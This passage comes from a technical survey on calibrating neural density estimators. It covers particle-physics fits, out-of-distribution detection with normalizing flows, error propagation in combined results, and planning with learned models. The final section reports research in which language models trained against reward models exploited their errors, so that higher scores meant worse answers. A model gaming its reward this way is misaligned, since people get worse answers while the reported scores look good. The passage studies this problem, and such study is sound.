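Nuisance parameters cover only the errors that physicists have anticipated. As a further test, ATLAS replaced the simulation of the main background with one from a different program, and the fit still recovered the correct µ. Both programs calculate the central part of the collision to the same level of approximation, so this test could miss an error that they share. The method paper also recommends checking whether the fit determines a nuisance parameter more precisely than the outside measurement did. If it does, that can mean that the description of the uncertainty is too simple and that the network is relying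 on details nobody trusts.

### An error bar on the ratio itself

The Neyman construction gives an error bar on µ but none on the density ratio, which physicists also use for other purposes, such as reweighting simulations. Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles*, propose a way to get one. They write the log ratio as a weighted sum of M networks,

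log r(x) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x),

which explains the name "wifi". They train the networks fᵢ, freeze them, and fit the weights wᵢ on separate data. A standard formula then gives the covariance matrix C, which describes how uncertain the fitted weights are and how their errors are related. The variance of the log ratio at x is

σ²(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) Cᵢⱼ fⱼ(x), summed over i and j.

For example, suppose two networks output 1.0 and 1.2 for a collision, and both weights are 0.5. The log ratio is 1.1, so the ratio is 3.0. If each weight has a variance of 0.04 and their covariance is −0.03, then the variance of the log ratio, σ², is 0.04 + 0.058 − 0.072 = 0.026. The standard deviation is 0.16, so the one-standard-deviation range for the ratio is roughly 2.6 to 3.5. Another formula gives the resulting uncertainty in any parameter estimated from the ratio.

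Fitting the weights can correct some errors that an ordinary ensemble cannot detect. If the true log ratio is 0.2x and every network learned 0.16x, their average is wrong even though they agree perfectly. Weights that add up to 1.25 remove the error. But no choice of weights will help if none of the networks uses an important feature of the data.

Benevedes and Thaler measured coverage with ten rounds of training and 300 trials per round. In their first example, they estimated the ratio of two Gaussians whose centres are 0.2 standard deviations apart. The intervals for the log ratio were too short with a few networks but had about the right coverage with 16. They then estimated what share of a mixed sample came from one of the Gaussians. Their intervals had close to the stated coverage for all six shares they tried, from 1% to 50%. An ensemble with equal weights and no allowance for errors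 in the ratio had average coverage that was too low at every share.

The task in the second example was to estimate what share of simulated jets were started by quarks rather than gluons. This required 32 networks. Training each network on a resample of the data worked clearly better than dividing the data into 32 separate parts, probably because the parts were too small to train good networks. The equally weighted ensemble again had too little coverage, and its estimates were biased by an amount that changed from one training to the next.

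The method assumes that some set of weights reproduces the true ratio. This is rarely exactly true, so in practice the remaining error has to be small compared with the stated uncertainty. In the talk *Frequentist Uncertainties on Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles*, Benevedes (2025) called this assumption "Potentially a big problem!" and later "Maybe fine in practice!" The formulas also treat the networks as fixed, so the weights need separate data, although reusing the training data did no visible harm in the cases tested. The stated uncertainty does not include errors in the simulator.

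Choosing the number of networks is difficult too. If there are too few, no combination fits the true ratio, and if there are too many for the amount of data, the estimates become biased. In the Gaussian example, the bias with 32 networks was about as large as the random scatter, though a correction removed most of it. Benevedes and Thaler regard coverage tests as unnecessary in routine use, but they used those tests to find that one problem needed 16 networks and the other 32. *Wifi ensembles for nsbi4hep* (Kang, 2026) describes work in progress on adding the method to a software package for particle physics.

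### Which fields could afford this

Training the ensembles of 500 networks for the method paper took about 4,000 GPU hours, even though its simplified analysis had only three processes and two sources of systematic uncertainty. A full analysis usually has 10 to 20 processes and 100 to 200 sources. The Neyman construction also requires two fits for each simulated experiment, and each fit to a few thousand collisions takes around ten minutes on one processor core. At that speed, 15,000 experiments at each of 20 values of µ would take about 100,000 core hours, or four days on 1,000 cores.

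Because collisions are independent, ATLAS can assemble each experiment in the construction from a random selection of collisions it has already simulated. This takes far less computation than simulating new collisions for every experiment. Fields whose data consist of many independent events can reuse simulated events in the same way.

Fields with fast simulators and few unknown parameters could also use the construction. The fastest simulators in the 2021 benchmark complete 1,000 runs in 0.2 seconds, so 300,000 simulated experiments would take one minute, and an amortized network could analyse them quickly. Gravitational-wave astronomers could probably use it for one or two parameters, since a network such as DINGO-BNS analyses a signal in about a second. Covering all 15 parameters of a black hole merger would be impractical, because a grid with ten values for each would have 10¹⁵ points.

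Cosmologists with slow simulators could not follow the same protocol, because 300,000 simulations at 800 CPU hours each would take 240 million CPU hours. A smaller version may be possible for a single parameter. The study of cosmic initial conditions already had 1,000 simulated universes with f_NL = 0, enough to set a threshold at that value with 68% coverage, to within about 1.5 percentage points. Constructing an interval would require similar sets at other values of f_NL.

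## Image models that rated unfamiliar pictures as more likely

Density estimators are also used to decide whether an input resembles the training data, a task now called out-of-distribution detection. Researchers long left this use unchecked. A classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles returns a label for any picture, even one of a house number, and may be highly confident in it. In scientific problems, disagreement within an ensemble or a low sampling efficiency can flag unfamiliar data. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed a seemingly simpler method, which was to train a density estimator on the inputs x themselves and distrust the classifier wherever the estimated density p(x) is low.

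### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this method can fail completely. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow for images, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and computed the likelihood of pictures from SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View). They repeated the test with a model trained on FashionMNIST (thumbnails of clothing) and pictures from MNIST (handwritten digits). The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

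| Flow trained on | Its training images | New images from the same set | Images from the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.08 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The flow therefore gave a typical house number about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of a typical new photograph. A detector that flags images with low likelihood would have flagged the photographs and accepted the house numbers.

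The same thing happened with other pairs of datasets. A flow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, gave SVHN a higher likelihood than the portraits. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, gave SVHN a much higher likelihood than ImageNet images, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 a modestly higher one. But a flow trained on SVHN's house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than the house numbers. Two other kinds of density model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, had the same fault. The gap was present throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five flows barely changed it. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 flow.

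### The densest point is not a typical one

Part of the explanation is that high density does not mean what intuition suggests when there are thousands of dimensions. Take a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions. At distance r from the centre, its log density is

log p(x) = −r²/2 + constant,

which is highest at the centre. But r² is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that each average 1, so a random sample has r² close to 1,000 and r close to 31.6. The distance varies by only about 0.7, and practically all samples lie between 29 and 34. The density at the centre is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, times the density at a typical sample. Even so, no sample ever lands near the centre, because the region around it has almost no volume.

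Now suppose that unfamiliar data come from a distribution with the same centre and half the width. They lie about 15.8 from the centre, where the first distribution's log density is −125 plus the constant, compared with −500 plus the constant for its own samples. The unfamiliar data therefore look far more likely. The test works in the opposite direction, because a model of the narrow data gives its own samples a log density of −500 plus its constant and gives the wide data −2,000 plus the same constant.

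Nalisnick and colleagues explain the image results in much the same way. The house numbers in SVHN and the photographs in CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. For flows that stretch the space by the same factor everywhere, a rough approximation predicts that SVHN will get the higher likelihood, whatever the network's weights. Greying the images, which reduces their variance, also raised their likelihood.

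This account assumes that the flow models its training data reasonably accurately, which is doubtful. A perfect flow would map CIFAR-10 photographs to Gaussian noise at a distance of √3072, or 55.4, from the centre. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, found that Glow put CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images at average distances between 42 and 54, so even the familiar CIFAR-10 photographs were closer to the centre on average than typical Gaussian samples are.

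### Density depends on the coordinates

Another problem would remain even with a perfect model, because densities, like the credible regions based on them, depend on how a quantity is expressed. If the sides of a set of squares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 centimetres, every side length in that range has the same density. But if the squares are measured by area, a square with 9-centimetre sides has one ninth the density of a square with 1-centimetre sides.

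Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, generalise this argument. For almost any distribution, they construct an invertible change of coordinates that gives each point any chosen density, so it can reverse the ranking of normal and unusual inputs. They prove that even when the data must follow a fixed distribution, such as a Gaussian, a further transformation can swap the densities of a normal input and an unusual one without changing the overall distribution.

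They also construct an image from mostly dark pixels and a few white ones. A person would call the white pixels unusual. But if dark pixels are 1,000 times as common and spread over 1,000 times as much of the colour space, both kinds have the same density. An exact density model then accepts the white pixels as normal and flags a particular shade of dark grey. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example in which a change of coordinates hides a signal from any search for low-density events.

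Ratios of densities do not have this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. An ordinary density threshold can be read as a ratio test whose denominator is a uniform distribution. Consistent with this, *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the optimal detector if the unfamiliar data are uniformly distributed. Images with uniformly distributed pixel values look like television static, unlike pictures of house numbers. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, the likelihood separated static perfectly from CIFAR-10 photographs.

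### What flows learn from pixels

The argument about coordinates shows that detection can fail, but not why house numbers in particular get such high likelihoods. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the reason in the flows' architecture. A common type of layer splits the pixels into two sets, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. A small network predicts the black squares from the white ones, and the layer subtracts the prediction and magnifies what remains. The more it can magnify without producing large values, the higher the likelihood.

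In almost any picture, neighbouring pixels have similar colours, so a network trained on clothing also predicts the pixels of handwritten digits well. Plain backgrounds are the easiest to predict. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the likelihood a PixelCNN trained on clothing gave an image had a correlation of 0.85 with the image's share of background pixels.

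Kirichenko and colleagues tested their explanation by narrowing the small networks so that they passed on less local detail. The flow trained on clothing then gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits. The same change helped the flow trained on portraits, but that flow still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than portraits. On tabular data, where a column carries more meaning than a single pixel, ordinary flows already gave familiar data the higher likelihood.

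### Why the fit did not reveal the fault

These were good models by the usual standard. The CIFAR-10 flow had almost the same likelihood on new photographs as on its training set, and its 3.46 bits per dimension was close to the 3.35 of a larger published version.

A simple calculation shows how little this says about novelty detection. Suppose a flow p fits new photographs equally well and gives house numbers practically no density, which would make it an excellent detector. Let r be the flow trained on house numbers, which needs 2.057 bits per dimension for them, and mix the two:

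q(x) = 0.99 p(x) + 0.01 r(x).

For a photograph, the mixture q is at least 0.99 p, so it needs at most log₂(1/0.99) = 0.015 bits more than p, out of about 10,600 bits per image. For a house number, it needs at most log₂(100) = 6.6 bits more than r, for a total of at most 2.059 bits per dimension. The mixture therefore gives house numbers a much higher likelihood than photographs, yet it fits new photographs practically as well as p does. No realistic number of held-out photographs would be enough to distinguish the good detector from the bad one.

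Kirichenko and colleagues prove a related result, that for any bounded density there is another that matches it on every training image and is arbitrarily high on any finite set of other images. Which of these densities training finds depends on the network's design. They also show that flows are flexible enough to separate two image sets when trained to give one a high likelihood and the other a low one.

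A novelty detector therefore has to be tested on unfamiliar data. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random unfamiliar input a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Raw likelihood has an AUROC of about 0.1 when CIFAR-10 is the familiar data and SVHN the unfamiliar, much worse than guessing. Reversing the score would work for this pair but fail on static.

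### Typicality tests, ratios and ensembles

If unfamiliar data can have too high a likelihood, an obvious remedy is to flag both extremes. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, compute

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H |

for a batch of M inputs, where H is the average of −log p over the training set. They flag the batch if the result exceeds a threshold that 99% of batches of familiar data stay below. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms.

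The test fails when both data sets have the same typical likelihood. A flow trained on portraits gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost exactly the likelihoods it gave portraits. A PixelCNN trained on clothing likewise gave almost the same likelihoods to clothing and to NotMNIST, a set of letters in different typefaces, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters. Kirichenko and colleagues add that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar.

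Ren and colleagues instead use a ratio of densities. They train a second model on copies of the training data in which they have replaced a random share of the values, typically 10% to 20%. This destroys the content but leaves the general background statistics. The score is

log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the background model. If both models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

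Their main application was identifying bacteria from stretches of DNA 250 letters long. A classifier for this purpose will often receive DNA from species not yet described. They trained on classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested on classes discovered after 2016. Raw likelihood depended heavily on how many of the letters were G or C, which is a poor guide to whether a species is new. The ratio mostly removed this dependence, but it still ranked about one pair in four wrongly. The method also needs a suitable amount of random replacement, which they chose using additional unfamiliar data.

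Choi and colleagues train five density models and score an input by the mean of its five log densities minus their variance. If all five log densities are 10, the score is 10. If they are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, the mean is 15 but the variance is 50, so the score is −35. The table compares the AUROC of raw likelihood with that of both repairs.

| Repair | Familiar and unfamiliar data | Raw likelihood | After the repair |
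|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, Ren and colleagues | CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Ratio, Ren and colleagues | FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Ratio, Ren and colleagues | known bacteria, new bacteria | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Ensemble, Choi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, Choi and colleagues | FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Ensemble, Ren and colleagues | FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.09 | 0.22 |
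| Ensemble, Ren and colleagues | known bacteria, new bacteria | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The ensemble's perfect score is hard to rely on. Nalisnick and colleagues tried to reproduce it with five Glow models, but the house numbers scored as well as the photographs or better. They checked two differences in the training procedure, and neither explained the discrepancy. Choi and colleagues themselves write that the method should not work in theory, because an ensemble of Gaussians still gives its best score to the atypical point at the centre. Their ensemble also could not tell upside-down photographs from upright ones (0.50). This would be expected if flows mainly learn how neighbouring pixels are related, since turning a picture upside down hardly changes those relationships.

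Raw likelihood does better on some other data. On credit card transactions, a single density model trained only on normal transactions detected fraud with an AUROC of 0.946, and the ensemble raised this only to 0.947. A classifier whose training data included fraud reached 0.991.

### Density models on learned features

Flows trained on pixels learn too little about content, so one can instead train them on the output of a network that already recognises objects. Kirichenko and colleagues used 1,792 features from a network trained on ImageNet. Flows trained on the features of portraits or house numbers detected the other image sets almost perfectly. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was only 0.73, though still far better than with pixels. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, found that a classifier also tends to make errors where a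 density model of its features gives a low probability.

The features can, however, leave out what makes an input unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training did not require it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. A standard detector, which fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, had an AUROC of 0.537. A better density model of the same features could not have recovered the missing information.

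Irrelevant features can hide the difference even when it is present. With several larger networks, Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best distinguished a given unfamiliar data set from familiar data, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. This required examples of the unfamiliar data, and a selection that helped with one data set made detection worse on others.

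### Detection in 2026

Likelihood ratios are still used, but *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, points out that each kind of data needs its own background model. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that detectors trained with randomly perturbed images in place of real unfamiliar data fail on some data sets. According to *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the established repairs are limited because they all reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood.

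Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, test the noise a flow produces from each image instead of using the image's likelihood. If the image is familiar, the thousands of values in the noise should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One test compares the distribution of the values with a bell curve, and the other looks for regular patterns by checking whether a few frequencies dominate. They flag the image if either result is extreme compared with those for familiar images, which lets them set the false alarm rate in advance. The method uses an observation by Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) that the outlines of unfamiliar digits were still visible in a flow's noise.

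The new method consistently did better than raw likelihood, a typicality test and a method that combines several statistics of the flow, and it was not biased towards simple images. But Le Lan and Dinh's theorem about exchanging two points applies here too. Two flows can both turn the training data into perfect Gaussian noise and still send the same unfamiliar image to different places, one typical and one not. The support for the method is therefore experimental. It will also miss more unfamiliar images if the flow is poorly trained.

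Such experiments are easy to get wrong. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier detector that separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.999 when the smaller images were enlarged to match the larger ones. When the larger images were shrunk instead, the AUROC fell to 0.502. The detector had apparently been responding to the blur caused by the enlargement.

Some recent detectors are built for a single task. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) detect mispronounced speech sounds, and get better results from the path along which a flow moves each sound than from the sound's likelihood. *FlowGuard* (2026) protects the intrusion detectors of energy systems against attackers who try to copy them by sending artificial queries. It uses likelihood, but only after a check on the data and model at hand showed that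 suspicious queries scored low. It therefore flags queries whose likelihood falls below the range of legitimate ones. This test would miss queries with unusually high likelihood, as it would have missed the house numbers in 2018.

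## What goes wrong when unchecked estimates feed further calculations and decisions

People usually use a posterior in further calculations. An engineer uses one to find the chance that a load exceeds a limit, a cosmologist combines hundreds of them into one result, and a planning program uses a predictive distribution to choose the action with the best predicted outcome. An error that looks modest in a coverage test can grow a hundredfold or make no difference, depending on the calculation.

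### Rare events

Take the Gaussian posterior whose stated width is 0.7 of the true width, and assume that its centre is correct. If it gives a 1% chance that the quantity exceeds some limit, the limit lies 2.33 stated standard deviations above the centre. That is only 1.63 true standard deviations, so the real chance is about 5%. The rarer the event, the larger the error:

| Stated probability | Real probability | Real divided by stated |
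|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 5.2% | 5.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 |
| 0.01% | 0.46% | 46 |
| 0.0001% | 0.044% | 440 |

Unchecked estimates do the most damage in decisions about rare but serious harms. If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above 0.1%. A user whose network gives 0.05% will skip it, but the real probability is 1.1%, so skipping it leads to an average loss of about 11.

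A network can also pass a coverage test and still be wrong about the tails. Suppose a network that can only output a single Gaussian learns the correct mean and variance, but the true posterior is a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. The network's 95% interval covers 94.7%, close to the stated level, but an event it assigns a probability of 0.1% happens 0.5% of the time.

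### Combining many results

Suppose that N independent observations all depend on the same parameter, and that each gives a posterior of width σ. The combined posterior has a width of σ/√N. If every centre is too high by b × σ, the combined centre is too high by the same amount, which is b√N combined standard deviations. A bias of b = 0.1 barely affects a single result, where the "95%" interval still covers the true value 94.9% of the time. With 100 results, the bias is one combined standard deviation and coverage drops to 83%. With 1,000, it is 3.2 combined standard deviations and coverage drops to 11%.

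Errors in width don't grow like this. If every estimated width is 0.7 times the correct one, the combined width is too. Biases in random directions mostly cancel. The danger is a small bias that all the results share, which takes many test cases to detect. The average error over n test cases has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations, so a bias of 0.1 standard deviations reaches two standard errors only with 400 cases. To be sure that a bias is harmless when N results are combined, one needs several times N test cases.

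Even a perfect network can produce such a bias if the user simply multiplies its posteriors, because this counts the prior N times. With a Gaussian prior ten times as wide as the measurement error, a true value one prior width from the centre shifts each posterior by about 0.1 standard deviations towards the prior's centre. The correct combination uses the prior once:

p(θ | x₁, …, x_N) ∝ p(θ) × r(x₁ | θ) × … × r(x_N | θ),

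where r is the ratio of likelihood to evidence that a ratio estimator learns.

Tests of general relativity that combine many events are vulnerable to shared bias. *Testing general relativity with gravitational-wave catalogs* (Moore, Finch and colleagues, 2021) adds a parameter that is zero if the theory is correct. For an event with signal-to-noise ratio ρ, the estimate of this parameter has a standard deviation of 1/ρ. An imperfect wave model shifts the estimate by up to √(2M), where the mismatch M measures how far the model's wave is from the real one, so the bias can reach ρ√(2M) standard deviations. For ρ = 20 and a mismatch of 0.001 it is 0.9, too small to cause concern for a single event. But combining ten events with the same bias would give a result 2.8 standard deviations from general relativity, and combining thirty would give 4.9. Moore and colleagues estimate that 10 to 30 events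 with a signal-to-noise ratio above 20 could produce false evidence of new physics in the worst case, where the model error exactly imitates a departure from the theory.

Biases in random directions do not always cancel across events. If each event can have its own departure from general relativity, researchers multiply the events' Bayes factors, which compare how well general relativity and the alternative explain the data. An event with bias b then adds an average of (1 + b²)/2, minus a penalty for the extra parameter, to the log of the combined factor, whatever the bias's direction. If (1 + b²)/2 exceeds the penalty, the false evidence against general relativity grows in proportion to the number of events. *Accumulating errors in tests of general relativity with gravitational waves* (2022) confirmed that such errors can wrongly disfavour general relativity, and found that overlapping signals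 make the problem worse.

Shared bias can also make an analysis find a pattern that does not exist. *Population-level correlations in Bayesian statistics* (2026) gives each event two unrelated parameters and biases both by related amounts. The analysis then finds a correlation between the parameters. A larger catalogue narrows the spread of the results but hardly moves them towards zero.

### A hundred lenses

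In *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation*, Jarugula, Nord and colleagues (2026) combined a neural network's results for many gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs. The network uses images and some additional measurements to infer the density of matter and w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, which is −1 in the standard model of cosmology. A single lens cannot separate matter density from w, so they added up the network's log ratios for 100 lenses. They trained the network on about two million simulated images and tested it on 100 simulated universes with 100 lenses each.

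The combined posteriors were overconfident. Some put w at the edge of the allowed range, far from the true value, with a very small error bar. Neither balanced training, which pushes the classifier towards less confident outputs, nor four times as much training data solved the problem. Jarugula and colleagues therefore multiplied the summed log ratio by 0.175, a factor chosen to make the ranks as uniform as possible on 50 other simulated universes. For a Gaussian posterior, this makes the error bar 2.4 times as long, as if only 17 or 18 of the 100 lenses had been used. They also added a constant to the log ratio, intended to correct bias, but this has no effect because the constant cancels when the posterior is normalised.

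A factor chosen for 100 lenses may not suit a different number, and upcoming surveys should find around 100,000. If the overconfidence comes from a bias of typical size b that all the lenses in a universe share, the correct factor for N lenses is 1/(1 + Nb²). A factor of 0.175 for 100 lenses implies a b of 0.22, and the correct factor for 1,000 lenses would then be 0.02.

The correction made the ranks more uniform over the whole test range, but less uniform for w in three of nine smaller regions and for the density of matter in three. In the region that contains the standard model's values, coverage for w was almost right before the correction and much too high after it.

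### Inferring a population

Sometimes the parameter values differ between observations, and the scientist wants to know how they are distributed. Wagner-Carena, Park and colleagues (2020) studied this problem for gravitational lenses in *Hierarchical Inference With Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their networks estimate eight parameters per lens, including how steeply the galaxy's density falls with distance from its centre. The 400,000 training lenses cover a deliberately wide range of parameter values, and the distribution of these values acts as the prior in every posterior. If real lenses are distributed differently, each posterior is biased towards the training distribution.

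A population model can remove this pull. If η describes the real population, for instance by the mean and spread of each parameter, then

p(η | all data) ∝ p(η) × the product over lenses of (1/S) Σ p(θₛ | η) / p₀(θₛ),

where the θₛ are S draws from the network's posterior for one lens and p₀ is the training distribution. Dividing by p₀ takes out the training prior, as in importance sampling. Once η is known, the same weights correct the posterior of each lens.

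Wagner-Carena and colleagues tested this on three simulated populations of 1,024 lenses. The first had the same centre as the training set but was much narrower. The original posteriors were too wide for it, and the weights made them almost perfectly calibrated for the two more flexible of the three networks. The second population was also shifted by one standard deviation of the training set in every parameter, so only 22 of the 400,000 training lenses lay in the same region. The posteriors were overconfident, and the weights only partly corrected them. For the steepness of the mass profile, the population mean from the two more flexible networks was off by only about 8% of the shift, but the true population values lay outside the 95% regions of all three networks.

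The third population resembled observed lenses, in which some parameters are correlated. The two better networks recovered the correlation between steepness and lens size, although the training set had no such correlation. They underestimated how many galaxies are nearly round, apparently because the training set contained few such galaxies.

This work also adds to the reasons not to prefer wide posteriors in general. The spread of the measured values comes partly from real differences between lenses and partly from measurement error:

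variance of the estimates = real variance + error variance.

If both terms on the right are 1, the estimates have a variance of 2. An analyst who overestimates the errors by a factor of 1.3 subtracts 1.69 instead of 1 and concludes that the real variance is 0.31. With a factor of 1.42, nothing is left and all the lenses seem identical. When Wagner-Carena and colleagues made a network progressively underconfident, the inferred spread of the population shrank in this way, even though the network's best estimates had become slightly more accurate. A scientist who follows Hermans and colleagues' advice to err on the side of caution can therefore badly underestimate how much a population varies.

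Later studies use the same approach. *From Images to Dark Matter* (2022) applies it to small clumps of dark matter and tests it on galaxies and populations that were not in the network's training data. *Lens Modeling of STRIDES Strongly Lensed Quasars using Neural Posterior Estimation* (2024) uses Gaussians throughout, so that an exact formula replaces the sum over draws. But a Gaussian cannot match a skewed or bimodal posterior and is then sometimes too wide, as *Lens Model Accuracy in the Expected LSST Lensed AGN Sample* (2025) notes.

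Reweighting cannot supply draws where the first posterior has none, which was also its weakness for single gravitational-wave events. *Sampling the full hierarchical population posterior distribution in gravitational-wave astronomy* (2025) points out that draws run short exactly where the population differs from the original prior, which is where the population is most informative. The paper instead infers the population and all the individual events together. In the cases shown, its results agree with those from reweighting and cover the distributions better.

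### Planning with a learned model

A planning program uses a model to predict the result of each possible action, then picks the action with the best prediction. It therefore tends to pick actions that the model overestimates. If 100 actions are equally good and the model's estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for the best-looking action is too high by 2.5 standard deviations on average. The "95%" interval contains the true value 95% of the time for an action chosen at random, but only 8% of the time for the action the program picks. A coverage test on random actions would not reveal this problem.

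Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether better calibration leads to better decisions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Here it also learns a model that predicts the distribution of outcomes. The researchers corrected this distribution with a small function fitted on held-out data. For example, if demand for a product stays below the model's "90%" point only 80% of the time, the function changes that point's probability from 0.9 to 0.8.

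One task was ordering perishable goods for a supermarket chain in Ecuador. A network predicted sales of the 100 best-selling items over the next five days, and a planner compared 5,000 random ordering plans each day. The test covered three months of real sales. The score was the negative of the number of units that spoiled or that customers wanted but could not buy.

| Ordering method | Units spoiled | Units short | Score |
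|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with the corrected model | 7,466 | 9,327 | −16,793 |
| Planner with the original model | 3,148 | 17,358 | −20,506 |
| 1.5 times expected demand | 13,699 | 11,817 | −25,516 |

The correction reduced the total loss by 18% on these figures, though the paper's text gives 14%. The planner had been ordering too little before the correction. With the corrected model, more than twice as much food spoiled, but far fewer customers went without goods.

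In another set of experiments, the program repeatedly had to choose the option whose confidence interval for the reward had the highest upper end, so the width of the intervals affected every choice. On a set of census data, the correction raised the total reward from 208 to 604, out of a maximum of 1,200. It made no significant difference on artificial data that matched the model's assumptions. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the corrected program came close to the best known performance with half as much experience as the previous leading method.

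Malik and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model gives the correct expected reward for a given way of choosing actions. But a calibrated model can still be useless for choosing between actions, like the estimator that always returns the prior.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

The problem is harder when the program has only a fixed set of past data and cannot try out its plans, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The planner can then exploit an error in the model without ever learning that it was one. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward,

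penalised reward = r − λu,

where u is the model's estimated uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *MOPO* (2020), an early method of this kind, did much better with such a penalty than without one.

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked how well the uncertainty estimate u tracks the model's real errors. They first trained ensembles of models on data from one source and tested them on data from others. For HalfCheetah, the rank correlation between the ensemble's uncertainty and the real error was 0.82. They then let programs plan without an uncertainty penalty, kept those whose results the model overestimated most, and replayed their actions in the real simulator. The correlation fell to 0.61, so the estimate was less reliable on actions that a planner finds by exploiting the model. This drop doesn't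 always happen. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the correlation stayed at 0.79.

The ensembles were better at detecting large prediction errors than situations far from the training data. This is not necessarily a fault, because a model can be accurate in an unfamiliar situation, and a planner that avoided all unfamiliar situations would miss good actions.

Lu and colleagues raised the average score on 12 tasks from 34.2, for their version of MOPO, to 65.2 by tuning the penalty, the number of models and the planning horizon. The gain was not all due to better uncertainty estimates, since the planning horizon changed too. A single setting for all tasks, with a standard ensemble penalty and longer plans, reached 49.0. COMBO, a rival method that is cautious without estimating the model's uncertainty, had a reported average of 64.1, so good uncertainty estimates are not the only route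 to safe planning.

### Reward models that share mistakes

Some AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, would like systems to act cautiously when uncertain. A system may learn an imperfect model of what people value and then search for the actions that the model rates highest. The search can lead to situations unlike any in the training data, where high ratings are unreliable. The system could use an uncertainty estimate to decide when to hold back or ask for guidance, but the search may also find actions for which that estimate is wrongly low.

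Researchers have tested this idea on language models. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. The model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that people prefer the second answer is 1/(1 + exp(r₁ − r₂)). If the second answer scores 1 point higher, this probability is 73%. The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores. A reward model outputs a score rather than a probability density over possible scores, so the results below are evidence about ensembles, not about density estimators in general.

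Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes. Each set of 25 came from five language models pretrained with different random seeds, each then trained five times on the preference data. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when used to pick the best of 16 answers, two reward models built from different pretrained models chose different answers more than half the time on two of the tasks.

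Ensembles of five reward models helped. In one task, the language model wrote several summaries of a post, and either a single reward model or an ensemble picked one. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single model chose, 87.3% when the ensemble's members all started from the same network, and 90% when they started from five different networks. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their errors. When the language model was trained on the scores, a second judge that had not been trained on that data found more cases in which higher scores meant worse answers.

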